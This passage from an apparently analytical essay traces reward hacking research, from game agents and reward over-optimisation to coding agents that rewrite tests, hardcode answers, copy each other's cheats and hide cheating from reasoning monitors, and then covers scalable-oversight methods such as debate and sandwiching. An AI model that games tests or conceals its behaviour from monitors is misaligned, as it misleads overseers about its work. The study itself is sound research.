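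OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" but took it as a sign of a general difficulty. Clark and Amodei proposed learning from human demonstrations, asking people for feedback, and training on many similar games so that an agent picks up what racing games usually require. They hoped that Universe, OpenAI's new software for training agents on games and other programs, would help them find new failures quickly. Two weeks later Amodei (2017), in *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, presented the boat as "reward hacking in the wild". So Amodei, one of the people best placed to judge, thought that existing agents were good enough for this research. A general agreement to wait for better agents therefore does not explain why others stayed away from it.

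### The delusion box

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a reward hacking experiment based on the delusion box, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published in 2011. The box lets an agent rewrite what it observes, including its own reward. Hibbard (2011) sets out their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. If the highest possible reward at each step is 1, an agent that uses the box gets 1 every time, while an agent that deals with the real world averages less. A reinforcement learning agent will therefore choose the box if it thinks the box is likely enough to exist. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking a fixed goal or accurate predictions would do the same, but that agents seeking knowledge would not do so consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

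*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models reward tampering as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward before any tampering, r is the reward the agent observes, and d is a delusion function that depends on the state of the world. Normally r = ř, but in a fully deluded state d returns the same number whatever ř is. An agent that learns only from r has no reason to prefer the undeluded state.

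Amodei and colleagues wanted to try this with ordinary learning agents. They wrote that researchers could attach a delusion box to any environment, but that it would be more valuable to build environments in which the box is a natural part. In a rich physics simulation, for example, an agent might distort its own view by changing the light around it. They aimed to find learning methods that keep agents pursuing goals in the outside world across many such environments.

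*AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of reinforcement learning agents that runs in a web browser, included a simple version within a year. An agent that steps on a special tile in its grid can replace all its rewards with the largest number the software allows, about 10¹⁶. The accompanying text describes this as almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do. The example illustrates the problem well, but because its outcome follows from the definition, researchers cannot learn much from it about better learning methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* included a related task later in 2017.

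Neither of these is the rich simulation that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, and the capability explanation has some force here. An agent that explores at random will eventually step on a particular tile in a small grid, so the simple box was too easy to be informative. Such an agent is unlikely to find a way to bend light, so the natural one was probably too hard for the agents of the time. Coding agents later faced something close to the natural version, because the files that determine whether their work passes are often on the computer they are working on.

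### What happened when the agents grew

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether more capable agents hack their rewards more. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that the agent never trained on. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a similar one, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network. They then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

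For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these five, the fall was sudden and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the true goal includes a short average journey, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left its passengers stuck.

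Besides size, the precision of an agent's actions and the length of its training also mattered. In the traffic task, agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Hacking occurred even where proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand could have been falsely reassured.

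Some of these cases depend heavily on what Pan and colleagues chose to call the true reward. The diabetes agent was told to reduce health risk, and larger networks did reduce it, but they count as misaligned because they used more insulin, which would cost a poor patient more than the emergency visits it prevented. Many people would call that an incomplete goal rather than a hack. The traffic case is more convincing, since nobody wants a car that never leaves the ramp.

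The result shows that capability matters, but it is a problem for the capability explanation because some of the thresholds were within reach of 2016 hardware and nobody had looked for them systematically. Pan and colleagues also built a benchmark, Polynomaly, in which a detector has to spot bad agents by comparing them with a trusted one. The trusted agents were small networks chosen because they did not hack. One had a single hidden layer of four units, and the largest had two layers of 96. Much bigger networks were routine in 2016. The simulators and some of the training methods came later, but a researcher in 2016 could have written a proxy reward for an existing game and varied network size or training length.

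### Pushing a learned reward too far

RLHF gives rise to a form of reward hacking that researchers can measure precisely. The language model is trained to score highly on a separate, learned reward model, and if this training goes too far, the answers get worse in ways the score does not reflect. Measuring this with human judges is expensive because estimating small differences takes a great many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a reward model of six billion parameters, whose "gold" reward counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies.

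They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To express how far either method had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the model's choices have not changed. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

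Best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the gain at the start, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. Both depend on the size of the proxy and the data it learned from. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Taking the round values α = 1 and β = 0.25 gives the following:

| Answers generated (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward R |
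|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Choosing among 60,000 answers gives a lower true reward than choosing among ten, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. If a better proxy halves β to 0.125, the peak moves to d = 4 and the true reward there doubles to 2. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

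The smallest models Gao and colleagues used were small enough to build in 2016. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had about 60 million parameters, twenty times as many as the smallest proxy. Gao and colleagues also tried two reward models below 3 million parameters but left them out because they did little better than chance, so the reward models did need a minimum size, but a small one. The rest of the experiment was not possible in 2016, when no system could write sensible answers to a wide range of written instructions. The language model that wrote the answers had 1.2 billion parameters, and all the models came from the GPT-3 family, whose design dates from 2017 and later.

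The experiment could have been done without language, though. In Atari, the game score could serve as the gold reward and a small learned model as the proxy. The Atari agents of 2018 already showed the basic pattern, with a rising predicted score and a low real one. Gao and colleagues mention that theoretical work from 2020 had found very similar curves in toy environments. But researchers needed language models to show that the pattern holds for the kind of system people would actually deploy.

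Their results also complicate the finding that stronger agents hack more. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of six billion, the gap between proxy and gold reward barely changed, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only these two sizes. The OpenAI researchers also cautioned in 2022 that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so their experiments could not test that kind of reward hacking, and that the formulas might fail for systems capable of it.

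*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence K and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the ceiling on the gain by only about half. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation. These studies needed a trustworthy automatic score, which a good benchmark also provides, but they did not need a public leaderboard.

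### Coding agents and their tests

Programming made reward hacking much harder to ignore. A coding agent usually works until its program passes a set of automatic tests, so passing the tests is a proxy for writing a program that does its job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were tampering with tests or with scoring code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes the usual forms, in which agents work out which answer a test expects and write code that outputs it, rewrite the test files, or exploit the grading program.

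Intent is hard to prove in such cases, because a bad program can pass a weak test by accident. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids most of this difficulty by taking existing programming problems and making one expected value in the tests wrong. Every correct program fails the altered test, so an agent that passes it has almost certainly cheated. Amodei and colleagues had proposed much the same method in 2016, calling it "trip wires", weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in place and monitor. The idea became practical without new theory, once agents could read a problem, write a program for it and notice a way round the test.

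*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks, such as overlap between the training and test data, that an agent can exploit to score well. Judges classed 20.8% of Kimi K2.5's submissions as reward hacking, the lowest share among the seven agents tested, and 76.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's, the highest. The share was above 50% for five of the seven. Telling the agents not to rely on strategies that would fail on new data lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

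Some evidence, however, suggests that stronger models hack less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line data parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would, without adding any requirements. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker ones had larger gaps. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

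This counts against the idea that only strong systems hack rewards, though less than it first appears to. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails to make its parts work together also has a gap. Some gaps do come from cheating, as with a supposed compiler that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a measure that counts both incompetence and exploitation will tend to make weak models look worse. ImpossibleBench has the opposite weakness, since a model too weak to construct a cheat looks honest. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found this second effect in models that had learned to cheat in a small training task. They also cheated on other programming problems, but less often on harder ones, where a hack is more difficult to carry out.

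*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) illustrates how researchers now come to the subject. The researchers were building tasks to train coding agents and wanted to find those of the right difficulty. When they read what the models had done, they found that nearly every model had tried to hack the reward, even though they had hardened the environment against it. Some models recognised that they were in a benchmark and carried on. The problem was interfering with the researchers' other work, so nobody had to persuade them that it was real or give them a standard test for it.

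Language models have also made it possible to study what else changes when a system learns to cheat, which could not be done with the CoastRunners agent because it could only drive a boat. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. According to a summary of the paper, they tested successive versions of a model during training with ordinary questions, scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail somebody or leak data, and a realistic coding job that it could sabotage. Bad behaviour rose on all of these tests at about the time the model began to hack its rewards, which they defined as more than 2% successful hacks per training step. Two of Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no bad behaviour on the same tests.

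### Cheating that spreads

Vaid, at Harvard Business School, used ImpossibleBench to test whether agents pick up cheating from each other. The study had 17 experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance, and used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task, so it had an honest alternative to cheating.

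Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 agents when lone agents got this sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 when team agents with an empty record did not get it.

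When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70% versus 32%). That difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

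Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Submissions were not labelled. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12%. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread was not permanent.

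The models differed a great deal in how often they cheated. With one accepted cheat in the record, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It probably could have cheated, since it understood the fault well enough to report it. Two small open models with eight billion parameters also copied accepted cheats. So general ability does not determine how much a model cheats, and training and circumstances matter at least as much.

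The ranking of models is not stable either. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that hacks pass between coding agents, including open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But Vaid notes that in that paper an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks all have the same kind of flaw, a single wrong test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

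A case from DeepMind shows that agents can start cheating without anyone planting the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that had to prove mathematical statements for an automatic checker. One agent found that it could change what the symbols in a statement meant, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true while its text stayed the same. The system stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and learned from them. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. This is close to the delusion box that Amodei and colleagues wanted, because the weakness was a natural part of the environment and an agent discovered it.

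### Reports came before benchmarks

Reports of reward hacking in language models predate the interest in coding agents. Pan and colleagues trace one to work on text summarisation that Paulus and colleagues published in 2018. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that a summarising model optimised too far against a learned reward wrote summaries that people liked less. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published experiments on language models that tampered with their own rewards, and on reward hacking that carried over from one task to another.

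Dedicated tests for reward hacking came later. Polynomaly, from January 2022, covers only traffic and COVID simulations. For language models that write code, the benchmarks ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie appeared in 2025, and at least four more tests followed in 2026. Even in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the field had no quantitative way to measure reward hacking in coding agents. They overlooked the two 2025 benchmarks, but their claim suggests that no test had yet become the obvious standard.

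The gap between the first report and the first dedicated benchmark was about seven years for language models in general, but much shorter for coding agents. In March 2025, three months before METR's report, Baker and colleagues showed that a second model could read coding agents' reasoning and catch them cheating. When they made this monitor part of the training reward and trained hard against it, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Benchmarks for coding agents appeared before the end of that year.

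The capability explanation correctly predicts the order of events in coding. The benchmark explanation better fits the slower years before 2022, because language models were already hacking learned rewards in 2018 and 2020, yet few people studied the problem. However, those early models could do little besides summarise, so a defender of the capability explanation can say that they were still too weak. Benchmarks clearly sped up the research. For example, Vaid could run 17 experiments in quick succession largely because ImpossibleBench supplied problems on which software could detect cheating. Nobody has published yearly counts of papers on reward hacking that would show how much of the growth came before the benchmarks and how much after.

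### Which kind of weakness mattered

Weak systems did hack rewards, as the radio shows, and some of their hacks taught lessons that carried over to stronger systems. Learned rewards failed under optimization pressure in Atari agents and toy environments before Gao and colleagues measured the same failure in language models. Pan and colleagues found sudden shifts in behavior in networks that would have been small by 2016 standards.

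A narrower version of the capability explanation holds up. Many of the most informative experiments since 2024 need a system that can understand a rule and break it anyway. The boat had no instruction to finish the race, so its behaviour could not show whether an agent would obey one. It also had no reasoning in which to hide a cheat and no other agents to copy it, and it could not go on to sabotage code. Researchers needed language models to study disobedience, concealment and spread. They could have used weak systems to study which proxies fail, how suddenly, and under how much optimisation pressure, so weak capabilities don't explain why so few people did.

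## Scalable oversight and the need for capable models

The capability explanation fits scalable oversight better than it fit reward hacking, because the remedies proposed for scalable oversight often need a capable model. The fit is clearer for the problem that researchers now call scalable oversight than for the one that had that name in 2016.

### A problem of cost

Amodei and colleagues framed the difficulty of thorough checking as a learning problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but the researcher scores it on all of them. The simplest method is to learn only from the episodes where the agent sees its reward, which is usually very slow. They wanted agents that also use the remaining episodes, and so learn almost as fast as if they had seen every reward.

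"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes success as quite likely in cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, because the reward is so simple, even if the agent sees it in only 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next. An agent that rarely sees its true reward could learn to read the score on the screen instead, or could ask about a few useful moments, such as the frame in which an enemy ship blows up. Researchers could then make the game harder to supervise, for example by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one.

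None of this required stronger systems than those of 2016. Agents could already learn both kinds of task, and both are scored automatically. Amodei and colleagues also expected a good method to help reinforcement learning in general, so people with no interest in safety had a reason to look for one. Both explanations therefore predict that this version of the problem would attract research, and to some extent it did, under another name. One approach Amodei and colleagues listed was to train a model to predict the reward, then use its predictions in episodes where the real reward is missing. RLHF does much the same with people's judgements as the real reward, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues used it on Atari games and simulated robots. A count of papers that mention scalable oversight can easily omit this work.

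### From costly checks to superior systems

RLHF still needs somebody who can recognise good work. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) considered tasks where nobody can, such as designing a city's transit system, and called them "beyond human scale". A person can't judge a transit plan just by looking at it for longer, and evidence about how the finished system performs may take ten years to arrive.

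Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* (2026) describes it as supervising systems that are more intelligent than humans, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to systems whose capabilities may exceed those of the evaluator. All three cite the 2016 paper, although its section on scalable oversight is about evaluations that require too many resources and does not discuss supervisors less able than the system.

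The new meaning of scalable oversight makes the capability explanation true almost by definition. If the problem is to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisor, it can't arise in full until such systems exist. Bowman and colleagues noted that even in 2022 no system broadly exceeded human abilities. But narrow systems had already surpassed people at specific tasks. By 2017, Go programs played better than anyone who might have supervised them.

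*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go to explain how a weak judge might supervise a strong player. An amateur cannot tell whether a move recommended by the program AlphaZero is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends, when even a beginner can see who won. Researchers could have tested whether amateurs can use advice from strong Go programs that sometimes mislead them, but they would have learned only about a narrow kind of question, because the rules of Go settle every dispute and most real questions have no such rules.

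### Debate

Irving and colleagues' method applies the same idea to questions in general. Two agents receive a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The system trains by playing many such games against itself. After training, it can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

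The proposal depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues did not try to prove for people, which is that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The problems that H can settle with different kinds of help are as follows:

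| Form of supervision | What H evaluates | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| H answers alone | H(q) | P |
| H checks a proposed answer x | there is an x such that H(q, x) is true | NP |
| H judges a debate of polynomial length | there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ ... such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) is true | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP, so in theory a debate could let a limited judge settle very hard questions.

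For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below one million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice can't win by lying as long as Bob always finds a wrong half.

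That condition is demanding. The theorem assumes judges who never make mistakes and debaters with unlimited ability, and Irving and colleagues called the comparison only an analogy. They wanted debates in ordinary language but wrote that dialogue models were far from human performance, so they used pictures of handwritten digits instead.

Irving and colleagues first trained a small image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, which then chose between the two digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the researchers gave the win to the liar if any of the nine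 possible lies succeeded.

Both players had to name their digit at the start. When the liar could instead wait and adapt the lie to the pixels on view, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably a side effect of their rules, which let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not show the blank space where part of an 8 should have been.

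A search program, rather than neural networks, chose the players' moves, trying out 10,000 continuations before each one. A researcher could therefore have run almost the same experiment in 2016.

### Amplification

Christiano and colleagues took a different route to the same goal. Their method, iterated amplification, assumes that a person who can't answer a hard question can often split it into easier ones. It trains a model X with the help of a person H:

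1. H takes a question, puts smaller questions to X one at a time, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from records of this work to split questions and combine replies as H does.
3. H′ and X together answer a large number of new questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

The steps repeat throughout training. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. Once X can answer the simplest questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. No step needs an outside score, because the way H splits questions and weighs the replies defines the goal.

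Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems. One uses a permutation σ, a rule that assigns each of 64 items its own position in a list, and the task is to find where an item x ends up after k applications of the rule. To find σ¹⁰(x), the system asks for σ⁵(x), calls the result y, and then asks for σ⁵(y). The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

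Amplification solved all five. It was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on the correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. That difference would be enormous if people had to supply the data, but in these experiments a short hand-written program, not a person, played the role of H.

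### How much the stand-ins could teach

Christiano and colleagues chose problems that take little compute and are easy to score. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, and they expected that imitating a person on such tasks might require a high-quality language model.

The capability explanation needs judgements like these from the time, and the inventors of two leading methods published them in 2018. Their toy problems also had automatic scores, so a lack of scoring can't be why researchers learned so little about real oversight from the results. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions one direct follow-up to the digit experiment, in which Vojtěch Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier. Still, neither of the 2018 papers presented its problems as a benchmark for others to compete on, so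 these problems are not a clean test of what a good benchmark would have achieved.

Irving and colleagues' second reason for avoiding language was that dialogue was difficult even to evaluate. Someone who favours the benchmark explanation can cite the same sentence.

Amodei, who co-wrote both papers, discussed the subject again in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said that attempts at debate had been "really limited by the quality of the model". A person can judge a debate between two models only if it is coherent, and he thought this required the frontier models of the time or, on some topics, better ones. He added that inventing such methods is easy and that most of the work is finding out how they fail in practice. The argument served his company's interests, but it is consistent with what he and his co-authors had written in 2018,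 and with Christiano's later admission that he had expected debate to work on much smaller models.

Stronger models may also have given AI capabilities researchers a reason to work on the problem. One comment on the forum post *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* argues that once models are competent enough, people who work on capabilities will have strong incentives to find ways of training them beyond human level. The commenter sees no reason why companies would neglect the problem once it becomes tractable. On this view, more capable models make the experiments profitable as well as possible.

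### People in place of models

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed studying debate, in which two debaters argue before a judge, with people in place of the AI debaters. Irving and Askell agreed that debates in natural language were far beyond the AI systems of the time, but they did not think research on how people interact with such methods should wait for better systems. Many of the open questions were about the judges, and psychologists can study them without any machine learning. These include how well people can tell which debater is honest, whether that skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training can improve it.

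Irving and Askell also suggested, only as an intuition, that debate might work like an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument and correct a prejudice would reach better answers than they could alone, while a weak or biased judge would become easier to mislead. If so, debate would work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. That threshold does not depend on how strong AI systems were in 2016 or 2019.

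The inventors of debate had already tried a version with people. They built a website where two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them had to lie about it to a judge who could not see it. The players could talk freely and draw boxes, but each could reveal only one pixel. The honest player usually won. Irving and Askell were wary of this result because the judge could expose the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar but may be easy for a machine.

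They also tried a few debates about theoretical computer science with a layperson as judge. In one, even the layperson who had been present for the debate believed the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. Letting the judge ask questions throughout fixed this in the next attempt. They didn't need a language model to learn this small lesson about the rules of debate.

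Some experiments were therefore possible at once, but the record suggests that few people ran them. The research organisation Ought began testing in 2018 whether teams of people could answer hard questions by splitting them into parts. At OpenAI, the Reflection-Humans team spent the second half of 2019 on the human side of debate, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*. The team wanted non-expert evaluators to get correct answers out of experts. Using physics puzzles that confuse most people, it found that free-form debates worked badly even with intelligent, motivated judges, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions by calling them ambiguous.

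In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe further tests in 2020 with human judges and debaters, including paid contractors. The tests revealed what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot show the judge where the argument goes wrong. The reasoning in the prime number example fails for such arguments because it relies on Bob always being able to tell which half is wrong.

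Theorists were still working on this problem years later. *Calibrating Conservatism* cites a 2025 analysis of when debate remains reliable despite such arguments. The human-only experiments therefore produced at least one finding that still mattered after models improved, which counts against the idea that nobody could study scalable oversight meaningfully before strong language models arrived.

Experiments that used no models may have been rare because they were hard and expensive to run. Weak models can't directly explain their rarity. Irving and Askell listed what a good task needs. Experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. Tone of voice and hesitation must not give the liar away. There must be enough questions, judges and debaters to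 produce statistically meaningful results. Irving and Askell warned that suitable experts could be hard to find or expensive, and that most AI safety researchers lacked the training to run such studies.

This work is very different from downloading a set of pictures and reporting a percentage. That fits the benchmark explanation well, since machine learning researchers are reluctant to rely on human judges. Irving and Askell thought money could solve part of the problem because machine learning was well funded, but most of the money went elsewhere. Weak capabilities may be one reason. Debate is a method for training models, and before 2020 no model could have used the results. Researchers who expected to wait many years for such a model had less reason to pay for expensive studies in advance.

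People are also imperfect stand-ins for AI debaters. Subject experts may have little practice in building a false but consistent story, whereas a model could practise over millions of games. An honest side that beats human liars might still lose to a trained system. Researchers learn more when the honest side loses, because rules that amateurs can exploit are unlikely to withstand a stronger opponent. Human-only experiments could therefore have ruled out bad versions of debate early, without showing that a good version would work.

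### Between non-experts and experts

If nobody can check a system's answers, researchers cannot tell whether their oversight of it worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues then developed and tried out. The researcher picks a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people must get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has learned from both good research and nonsense.

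Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a multi-subject benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. The other used QuALITY, a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts.

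| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By cross-examining the model, people who worked with it did clearly better than people or the model could alone. Some asked about each answer option separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that an early mistake could not influence later replies. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and then looked them up in the story.

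The experiment had only ten participants, five on each task, who answered 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues left out one person per task, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, because the design did not suit people who outperform the model. Leaving them out makes the model's help look more reliable than it might be across a wider group. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors would not. Even so, they were overconfident. When the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

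Both explanations account for part of this result. The experiment needed a model that could discuss exam questions in dozens of subjects, and no model in 2016 came close. It also needed large sets of difficult questions with known answers, which other researchers had built for their own purposes. Without these sets, Bowman and colleagues would have had to pay experts to mark the work.

Sandwiching is also informative on a given task only while the model's ability is within a certain range. The model must know things that the participants do not, but it must not outperform the experts, because then nobody can mark its answers. Researchers who wait for stronger models may therefore find that models have gone from being too weak for a task to outperforming the experts on it.

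### Debate in ordinary language

The first tests of debate on real texts were discouraging. Two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues, both cited in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), report in their titles that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Weak models did not cause these results, because people had written the arguments. Bowman nonetheless made debate between AI systems with a human judge his main research agenda, as he explains in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which credits the 2018 proposal and the work that followed it.

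Later experiments went better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of them, by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate. In the consultancies with human advisers, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have pointed out.

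Comparing debate with consultancy somewhat favors debate. The consultant misleads the judge in half of all cases by design, so debate can beat consultancy without being much better than no help at all. The comparison makes sense if the alternative in practice is to trust a single model that may be deceptive, but it means the later successes contradict the null results of 2022 less than they first appear to.

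The most recent findings suggest that the benefit of debate depends heavily on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.61%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = .028). Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over. When weaker language models judged, the results ranged from significant improvement to decline, with no comparable gain in most settings.

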